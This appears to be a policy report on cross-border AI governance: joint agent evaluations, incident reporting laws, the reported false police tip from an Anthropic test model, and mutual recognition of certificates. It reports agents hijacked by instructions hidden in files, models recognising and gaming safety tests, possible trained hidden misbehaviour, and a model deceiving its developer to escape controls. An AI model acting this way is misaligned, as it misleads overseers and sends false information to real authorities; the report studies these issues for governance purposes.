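An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of agents in July 2025 in which every member except the United States took part. One half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

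Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. In a third kind, the request was innocent but a careless agent could do damage. For example, the user might ask it to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

| | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
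|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |
| Lowest and highest language | About 33% and 57% | About 14% and 35% |

These scores are much lower than in the multilingual test, but the larger model didn't necessarily do harm in the 54% of tasks it failed. An agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. The pass rate therefore doesn't separate harmful behavior from incompetence, and a regulator would want a figure for each.

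The agent test gives weaker support for the idea that safeguards work best in English. English came out slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a pass rate of 40% by about eight points in either direction.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives stronger support for using human judges who know the language. The two models used as judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also detected that the situation was artificial. One helped create a fake identity while advising the user to run such "simulations" responsibly.

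The other half of the exercise, led by Britain, tested hacking skills. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on the same tasks and varied the settings. One model became less accurate when the evaluators raised its "temperature", which makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. The models had run into bugs in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Two countries could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model because of a setting or a bug, which is a good reason to share protocols as well as scores.

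Smaller groups can continue this work without waiting for all ten members. Singapore and South Korea followed up by testing whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, using 12 routine office tasks such as onboarding a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### What local testers add

If Japan's regulator had relied on the English results, it would have expected about one in four jailbreaks to work on the weaker model, when nearly two in three worked in Japanese.

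Translating an English test would catch some of these faults, but others are caught only by people who know the country. One prompt asked what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms. The English answer advised the user to avoid the neighbour and report the matter, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour directly. The Canadian team that judged the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything illegal, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The same answer could have failed in a country where the copyright was still in force.

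Testing in other languages also benefits English speakers. In the multilingual test, both models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages, which an English-only test could not have revealed.

The institutes made these discoveries using the same prompts, software toolkit and guide for human judges. The discoveries are strong evidence for having local testers, but weak evidence for separate certification regimes. A country can contribute speakers, cases and legal knowledge to a joint test without requiring its own certificate. It may still want its own regime if it has no say over the joint test.

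### Who controls the joint tests?

Kenya judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual test, but it did not choose the models or the measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having authority over it. The members discussed which harms to cover, but Singapore wrote the guide for judges, built the scoring tools, ran the models in all ten languages and led the analysis.

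Kenya had a larger role in the agent test, where it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore still ran and scored them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any joint exercise, so it is unclear whether Kenya could repeat the test after a model update.

Income doesn't fully explain this, because Canada has no documented model runs either. The published records can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or were happy to leave that work to others. Adan and colleagues note that the software judges did worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tools. But they don't claim that one caused the other, and a shortage of training text in those languages could explain the poor results just as well.

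The Network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's most widely spoken languages, without an Indian institute taking part. India therefore had no formal say in the test, and the Network had no Indian partner to correct its mistakes.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of each exercise and have clear rights to publish. This seems cheap compared with building a rival regime. Some independent work needs little computing power. For example, Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled both the design and the computing for a speech recognition study that took about 20 hours of GPU time. Testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities costs far more, so smaller members would still need help to do it.

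### What a second and third test are worth

Suppose our Canadian company's triage chatbot has a serious fault, and the EU, China and India each have a 40% chance of finding it. If their tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If they share results, each government has a 78.4% chance of learning about the fault.

If regulators don't share results, there is still a 78.4% chance that at least one of them finds the fault, but only a 40% chance that a patient's own regulator does. Sharing results nearly doubles the chance that each regulator learns of the fault, without any new tests.

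Real tests are seldom fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each regulator has a 70% chance of finding an easy fault and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Each regulator finds 40% of faults on average, while three together find 97.3% of the easy faults and 27.1% of the hard ones, or 62.2% overall.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given government learns of the fault |
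|---|---|
| Three independent tests, results shared | 78.4% |
| Three different tests, some faults hard for all, results shared | 62.2% |
| Three identical tests, results shared | About 40% |
| Three tests, results not shared | 40% |

Three identical tests are little better than one, because a chatbot that passes the first will usually pass the others. Repeating a test can still catch a mistake by the first laboratory or an intermittent fault.

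Models that recognise tests are a more worrying reason why governments might miss the same problems, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could fool all three governments at once. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. If this continues, a fourth or fifth test before release may be less useful than one good system for monitoring products in use.

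The example also supports the case for a single regime. A joint laboratory with all three governments' budgets and their best staff would need to find only 62.2% of faults to match their separate tests in the more realistic case, which might be achievable. Separate tests also cause more false alarms. If each regulator wrongly flags a sound product 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 14.3%. Regulators should therefore respond to a foreign warning by retesting the product, not by banning it automatically. Data laws seldom prevent them from sharing the invented test cases needed for retesting.

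### Rivals test each other's models

Governments outside a common network test each other's AI, usually without the other side's help. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

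A safety regulator could find the low score reassuring, since a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to criminals, while a newspaper reader may conclude that Chinese AI is worse overall. The assessment did not name the American models, so the comparison is hard for outsiders to check. It also describes the models of July 2026, and a new version can score differently within months.

CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in September 2025. It reported that agents built on them were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The American evaluation was therefore partly political, as China's tests are, although CAISI had no power to keep DeepSeek off the market.

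In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for hacking and other dangers included foreign models. Each side has thus tested the other's models for some of the same dangers, though neither side's results count towards approval on the other side. Comparing methods for testing these dangers would be a natural way to start shared evaluations.

### Official talks between the United States and China

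The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, thinks they failed because the sides expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but according to the newsletter aisafetychina, they did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

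Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the growing number of incidents with advanced AI. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

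This is an improvement on two years of silence, but the announcement contains no agreement to test models together. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend modest exchanges of technical practice on cybersecurity, weapons and unreliable AI, involving both senior officials and technical experts. They would leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda. That would help avoid a repeat of Geneva, but Chinese evaluators would still have to study closed American models from the outside.

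### Why rivals distrust each other's results

The most obvious reason to doubt a rival government's evaluation is its motive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. It wants the assessments to cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which are sensible things to test, but it also wants to slow the global spread of Chinese AI. The editors of the Chinese journal 文化纵横, which translated the think tank's report in September 2026, describe it as a product of adversarial thinking. A Chinese developer would have good reason to doubt an assessment that served both purposes.

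Some suspicions are also hard to disprove. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare situations. A clean test result won't reassure anyone who believes the test misses such behaviour, and China could raise the same suspicion about American models.

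Unequal access to models makes comparisons even harder, and the BRICS evaluators that Ramaphosa proposed would face this problem too. A downloadable Chinese model may look more dangerous than a closed American one partly because the evaluators could remove its safeguards. It may also look less capable if they set it up badly.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. A rival government then has to trust part of the result without being able to check it.

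Two hostile governments could still reduce this distrust without showing each other their most dangerous questions. They could agree on the method, settings and scoring rules before either side runs the test, a practice called preregistration that the Network also recommends. Each side would then test one American and one Chinese model. If both found that the same model was easy to hijack, neither could easily dismiss the result as propaganda. If they disagreed, they could tell from the logs whether the cause was a different setting, a bug or a different idea of what counts as harm.

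## Reporting incidents across borders

Even good tests miss some faults, and regulators then depend on reports from the people who encounter those faults. Regulators in Delhi and Beijing could use the Lyon hospital's information about the triage chatbot and the six heart attacks, but none of the reporting rules compared below requires anyone to send it to them.

### What a reporting system has to do

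The law has to define which events people must report. If it covers only deaths, Lyon has nothing to report as long as all six women survived. Requiring a report for every wrong answer will overwhelm officials with trivial mistakes.

Reporting rules have to specify who must report an incident. Suppose a user has a heart attack after a chatbot gives them bad advice. The company has the chatbot's logs but may never learn of the heart attack. The hospital that treats the user can't see whether a model update caused the bad advice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting duty that relies only on a company's own monitoring would probably miss many incidents.

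A reporting deadline should leave time to check the facts, but its length can matter less than when it starts. Fifteen days from the first heart attack is a much stricter rule than fifteen days from when the company hears about it.

The system also has to protect confidential information, because companies hold back details that competitors could read, and data laws limit what a hospital can send. Officials then need to combine the reports, since a fault that looks like bad luck in one hospital may be obvious across twenty. They also need to warn everyone else who uses the product.

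The World Internet Conference rates countries on several of these points in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It also looks for official records of specific AI incidents that authorities have handled since 2024, which is a sensible check because a country can set up a reporting channel that never receives a report.

### Who must report what

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Start |
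|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
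| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
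| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI rules | Illegal content or illegal use of a public service | No fixed period | The competent authorities | No duty to publish reports | August 2023 |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Incidents above set sizes, such as a leak of a million people's data | Usually 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, or the sector's supervisor and the police | No duty to publish reports | November 2025 |
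| South Korea, AI Framework Act | No incident reporting duty | None | None | None | January 2026 |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | AI incident that could become a systemic risk | "Immediately" | Financial supervisor | None stated | 2026, voluntary |

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier version of New York's law required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1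 billion of damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition.

In the EU, who receives an incident report depends on the product. Under the 2026 amendments, companies whose high-risk systems fall under the AI Office's exclusive supervision report incidents directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Our triage chatbot is outside that supervision because it is a medical device, and the company would report the heart attacks under medical device law. For such devices, the AI Act's own reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

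Most other countries require less incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China. It lists 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident report, 19 of which state no consequence for not reporting. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding requirement in force for providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

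Several governments instead route AI incidents through reporting channels built for other purposes. India, for example, uses its six-hour reporting rule for cyber incidents. This saves time because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But as Schwab and colleagues point out, the channel's original reporting triggers still apply. An AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however serious it is. South Korea's Framework Act, by contrast, regulates large models but creates no channel for reporting incidents, although a draft notice under the Act may fill part of the gap.

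### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a site where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the form. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model also claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area, but left the name and contact fields empty.

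The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic called the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Did the tip meet the threshold? | Would it have informed a regulator abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
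| EU, high-risk systems | No, the duties had not begun and the event was in the United States | No | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | Only if Haiku 4.5 counts as a systemic-risk model | No, it caused no serious harm | No, the AI Office had no right to a report |
| California, SB 53 | To Anthropic, yes, but Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model | No, nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer | No |
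| New York, RAISE Act | Not until January 2027 | No, for the same reasons as in California | No |
| China, generative AI rules | No, Anthropic does not offer Claude there | No Chinese service was involved | No |
| China, cybersecurity rules | No | No, it was far too small | No |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | It has no incident duty to apply | There is no threshold | No |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | No, they cover financial companies | No | No |

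The laws arguably got this case right, since a spam message that no detective read is not worth a regulator's time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the tip was one of several false submissions. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them. A regulator might reasonably ignore any one of these forms and still want to know that a company's models keep sending false information to governments.

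Whether the delay was too long also depends on which law applies. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. If it found the Philadelphia tip on 24 September, it told the police 13 days later, which would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither deadline covers the two months before anyone at the company noticed. A legal duty to monitor what test models do on real websites would have shortened the delay more than a tighter deadline.

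Anthropic was also the only party that could easily have connected the tip to its model. The police had just an anonymous message in a spam folder. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers see most of the early signs of danger but have the least institutional incentive to report them. This asymmetry is a good argument for mandatory reporting.

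The White House responded on 9 October by saying that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement does not define an incident or name a penalty. The demand is much broader than California's reporting trigger, but the federal government may not be able to enforce it, whereas a court can enforce California's.

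Regulators abroad learned of the tip when Anthropic published its report. An Indian news agency carried the story from New Delhi the next day, 84 days after the tip. A direct warning could have been more useful than the news because, to protect the affected organisations, Anthropic withheld their names and some details. Police in Lyon or Delhi could have searched their spam folders in an afternoon if they had known the model's name, the dates and the exact wording of the tip.

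### Where California and the EU disagree

Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and, in Schwab and colleagues' summary, found that the two differ in the harm categories themselves. California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in EU law. Five events illustrate how little the two sets of reports would overlap:

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
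|---|---|---|
| A woman dies after the triage chatbot tells her to stay at home | Yes, within 10 days, under medical device law | Probably not, since a wrong answer is not loss of control |
| A hiring tool rejects people because of their ethnicity | Yes, once the high-risk duties begin | No |
| A frontier model tricks its developer into switching off monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Not as a serious incident | Yes, if catastrophic risk rises materially |
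| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, with no known harm yet | Not under the Act, but within 5 days under the voluntary Code | No |
| An AI agent sends the police a false tip that nobody reads | No | No |

California's SB 53 is aimed at disasters, while the EU's law covers a wider range of harm to individuals, so neither is simply stricter. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for leaving out moderate harm, such as a cyberattack that distresses 10,000 people but kills nobody. This is fair, though they slightly overstate the gap, because a single injury is enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of the model.

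Both laws mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm, so they leave out near misses, in which something dangerous happens but luck or a safeguard prevents the damage. The stolen weights in the table are an example. By the time anyone can show that they led to a death, it may be too late to contain them. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for stolen weights, loss of control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. They also find no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

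Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses but lets the company judge whether one seriously undermines its safety case. South Korea's financial guidelines call for a report as soon as a company thinks an incident may occur. That is a better trigger for reporting, but the guidelines are voluntary and cover only one industry.

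The other gap is that nobody has to add up small incidents. Suppose our triage chatbot is used in ten countries, and in each one it normally sends one heart patient a month home by mistake. One month, it sends home two in every country. A single country would see two or more by chance in about one month in four, so its regulator has little reason to react. But the ten countries together, which normally see ten cases, would see 20 or more by chance in only about one month in 290. Only someone with all ten reports can tell that the chatbot has probably got worse.

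Real cases can involve much larger numbers. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok's image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. An assessor who looked at one image at a time would rate the harm as moderate. EU financial law already requires banks to add together related computer failures with the same root cause. Doing this for AI is harder because the same fault can appear in products from several companies. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining those companies' reports.

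Some harms don't involve a single event that can be reported. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of this, since many of these people would have been ill anyway. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate, much as banks watch for a rise in fraud. Companies would first have to measure the same thing in the same way.

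They designed eight criteria and tested them on ten incidents of their own choosing. Five were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. Other assessors might have judged some of these differently. The exercise shows that the current definitions can miss serious incidents, but not how often this happens. A near-miss rule could also do harm if it produced so many reports that officials overlooked the important ones.

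### The OECD's common form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields in eight groups, and only some of them are mandatory. Here is how the Philadelphia tip might look in it:

| Group | What the fields record | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | What happened, when and where, who is reporting, and which system and companies were involved | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026; Anthropic is reporting |
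| Harm details | Type and severity of harm | A hazard, with no known injury or loss |
| People and planet | Who was or could have been affected, and which rights | Police, the victim's family and anyone who fits the description |
| Economic context | The industry and how widely the system is in use | Policing; the model was in internal testing |
| Data and input | Whether the data played a part | Randomly selected webpages |
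| AI model | What kind of model it is | A closed general-purpose language model |
| Task and output | What the system was doing and how independently | Inventing tasks and filling in web forms |
| Other information | Anything else that helps | Related cases, such as the visa applications |

The severity field is the most useful part of the form for near misses. The OECD uses "incident" for events that lead to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could. A country could therefore record the tip as a hazard without claiming that it hurt someone.

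The OECD itself is the clearest user of the form. Its AI Incidents Monitor applies the same definition and finds cases in reputable news media, so it couldn't have picked up the Philadelphia tip before October. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted its guidance on serious incidents to fit with the framework. But none of the laws compared above requires companies to use the framework, and the OECD has no power to require it.

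Other databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, includes alleged harm and near misses. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. Some of that increase may reflect more reporting rather than more failures, and nobody can settle this by comparing databases that count different things.

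### Is a shared form enough?

A shared form would save work. Our Canadian company could describe the fault once and send the same report to France and India, and officials could add the two countries' figures together without first checking whether "severe" meant the same in both. Sidhu and colleagues think several ways of sorting incidents can usefully coexist, because one may record the cause and another the harm. They worry more about conflicting legal definitions, since those determine who has to report.

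The five events above suggest that they are right. The EU would have a form for the death and California would have one for the deceptive model. Neither would have a form for the false tip, and a better-designed OECD form would not change that. Combining the reports could also mislead people. If Europe recorded 40 deaths linked to chatbots and California recorded none, a careless reader might conclude that chatbots are safer in California, when California had not asked for reports of such deaths. Each report should therefore state which law required it, or that it was voluntary.

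Countries could fix this without identical laws by keeping their own thresholds for fines and agreeing on a lower one for warnings, so that a company could report a near miss without admitting that it broke the law. India's government guidelines propose a similar approach, in which reports to an incident database would carry no threat of a penalty. The signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 also promise to share alerts about serious incidents, though only with each other.

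### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States responded by starting a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

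This suggests the body that collects reports of near misses should probably not also issue fines. The White House took the opposite approach in October when it called Anthropic's conduct "fraudulent" on the day the company disclosed it. The anger is understandable, but other companies may now hesitate to report minor incidents voluntarily. But aviation's leniency is mainly for individuals who make honest mistakes. The closest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who reports a fault but leave the company liable for any harm.

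Aviation's incident reporting system would be difficult to copy for AI. An airline has thousands of flights a day, but a chatbot can have hundreds of millions of conversations, and there is no agreed definition of a near miss in a conversation. Pilots know when they have nearly crashed and have a strong personal interest in keeping other crews from repeating the mistake, whereas a patient who got bad advice from a chatbot and recovered may never find out that it was bad. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

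Aviation's rules for foreign governments may be easier to borrow. Under an international convention, the country where an accident or serious incident happens must promptly notify the operator's country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. Investigators look for causes rather than blame. If the design is at fault, the country responsible for the design must send safety instructions to every country that has reported to it having that type of aircraft on its register.

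In our chatbot example, France would notify Canada, where the company is, and the United States, where the model comes from. Canada would know to warn India because India would have told it in advance that the chatbot was on sale there. This works for a product with a maker and a list of markets. If the chatbot ran on a model that anyone can download, nobody would have a complete list of the countries to warn.

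## Mutual recognition of test results and certificates

Suppose a laboratory in Toronto tests our Canadian company's triage chatbot and finds that it catches 95% of emergencies. The company wants regulators in Brussels, Beijing and Delhi to use this result instead of making it pay for three more tests. How much those regulators would have to trust Canada depends on what they agree to accept.

### Results, certificates and rules

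The smallest step toward mutual recognition is for a regulator to accept a foreign laboratory's measurements. India's regulator could accept the 95% figure from Toronto and still reject the chatbot because it requires 97%. The regulator only has to believe that the laboratory is competent and honest, and that it tested the version that will go on sale.

If India also accepts certificates, an assessor in Toronto decides whether the chatbot meets India's requirements, and the company can then sell it in India without another assessment. India has to trust the assessor's judgement and knowledge of Indian law, and trust Canada to remove assessors who do bad work.

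India could also accept Canada's rules as equivalent to its own, so that any medical chatbot legal in Canada would also be legal in India. India would then have to trust Canada's lawmakers and inspectors, including those who will change the rules after India has signed.

Harmonisation turns two different rules into one, and people often confuse it with equivalence. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of European and American consumer groups, explains that a mutual recognition agreement can work with either, or with the importing country's own rules.

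Most mutual recognition agreements use the importing country's rules. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 agreements, mostly for telecoms equipment, electronics and the inspection of medicine factories. They found only two cases in which countries accept each other's rules for goods in general: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on very close economic ties and shared institutions, and the EU also has a court that can overrule its members. The EU and China have no comparable ties or institutions, so equivalence between their AI rules as a whole seems a long way off.

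A government can also accept foreign test results and certificates without an agreement. Japan has done this for some electrical products and materials, because it considers agreements expensive to set up and maintain. Japan had recognised only seven foreign bodies when the OECD paper came out, and it wasn't clear why it chose those seven. India could do the same for the laboratory in Toronto. It would gain useful test results quickly, but Indian laboratories would get nothing in return.

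### Article 39

Under *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, a body from outside the EU may do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body either meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". The foreign body would still apply EU law, so a Chinese body that qualified couldn't use China's test questions in place of the European requirements.

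No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover AI yet. Under the European Commission's *Recital 127*, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and, in particular, pursue mutual recognition agreements, but there is no deadline. The EU's older agreements list the products they cover, so they don't automatically extend to the AI Act. The trade agreement with Canada, for example, covers toys and machinery but lists medical devices only as a possible later addition. For now, an assessor in Toronto can't approve our chatbot for Europe under either AI law or medical device law.

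Oddly, a recruitment software company in Toronto can assess its own product and sell it in the EU, but an independent assessor in the same city can't certify a face recognition system for sale there. Article 39 therefore matters mostly for biometrics and for regulated products such as medical devices, where the law may require an outside assessor.

Companies may find ways around the problem. When American boat makers needed European certificates in the 1990s, American assessors already did some of the work as subcontractors of European notified bodies. The makers still preferred this arrangement after an agreement gave them another route. An AI laboratory in Toronto might also work as a subcontractor of a notified body, although the notified body would remain responsible for the verdict.

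An agreement also needs updating whenever the law changes. The OECD lists about 20 product groups covered by the EU's agreement with Switzerland, including lifts, cableways and medical devices. New European rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, during a wider political dispute, and the EU did not update that part of the agreement. Swiss makers lost their easy access to the EU market, although their factories had not become less safe. An agreement on AI would face this risk more often, since AI rules change faster than rules on cableways.

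### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth abroad

ISO/IEC 42001 already has much of what cross-border recognition needs, **but it certifies a company's management, not the safety of any model.**

Suppose our Canadian company gets one from a certifier in Toronto. The certifier has to follow ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. Among other things, the standard requires auditors to understand AI. Canada's accreditation body checks that the certifier follows it. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the Canadian one, and bodies that pass such evaluations sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. Two global networks used to run these arrangements, the IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories. They merged at the start of 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation.

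Political rivals take part in this system. China's accreditation service, CNAS, and India's NABCB have both signed the arrangement for management systems, and both countries also take part in the one for laboratories. Russia's state accreditation service joined the laboratory arrangement in 2017. But an accreditor is recognized only for the kinds of work it has signed for, so a hospital that receives a Russian certificate for AI management should check whether the accreditor has signed for that kind of certificate.

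Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that these arrangements are voluntary agreements between accreditation or assessment bodies, which regulators can use but don't have to. A German hospital may well accept a certificate from a Chinese-accredited auditor, but the German authorities can ignore it.

Faveri and colleagues want certification and assurance to become the "unifying layer" between different AI rulebooks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate because the auditors, accreditors and international arrangements already exist. But countries risk recognising the certificate because it is easy to recognise, and treating it as evidence of something it doesn't measure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten AI governance instruments and gave ISO/IEC 42001 their top mark for assurance but "none" for impact. They point out that a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's high-risk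 assessment and the main American risk framework without doing its users any measurable good.

They also recommend regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. Mutual recognition makes these checks important because a company that can use one certificate everywhere has a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The accreditors could send the same fictional company file to auditors in Toronto, Shanghai and Mumbai and compare their findings.

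### What repetition costs

Companies want recognition mainly to avoid paying for the same test again. In a hypothetical example, five markets each require a €200,000 test of the same chatbot, so the company pays €1,000,000 in total. If 70% of the work is common to all five and the company does it only once, it pays €140,000 for that part and €60,000 in each market for the rest, or €440,000 in total.

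| Arrangement | Common work | Local work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each market repeats everything | None | 5 × €200,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 70% common, done once | €140,000 | 5 × €60,000 | €440,000 |
| 70% common, but China needs a separate test | €140,000 | 4 × €60,000 + €200,000 | €580,000 |
| 30% common, done once | €60,000 | 5 × €140,000 | €760,000 |

The company saves €560,000 if 70% of the work is shared, but less than half of that if only 30% is. China has a separate row in the table because the chatbot would probably have to run on a Chinese model there.

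Governments also pay for these agreements. They have to negotiate them and keep checking each other's assessors, which takes specialists, and AI regulators have few. If the five governments spent €10 million on their agreement, another invented figure, 18 companies would each have to save about €560,000 before the total savings exceeded that spending. An agreement is therefore much easier to justify for a product that hundreds of companies make than for the few most capable models.

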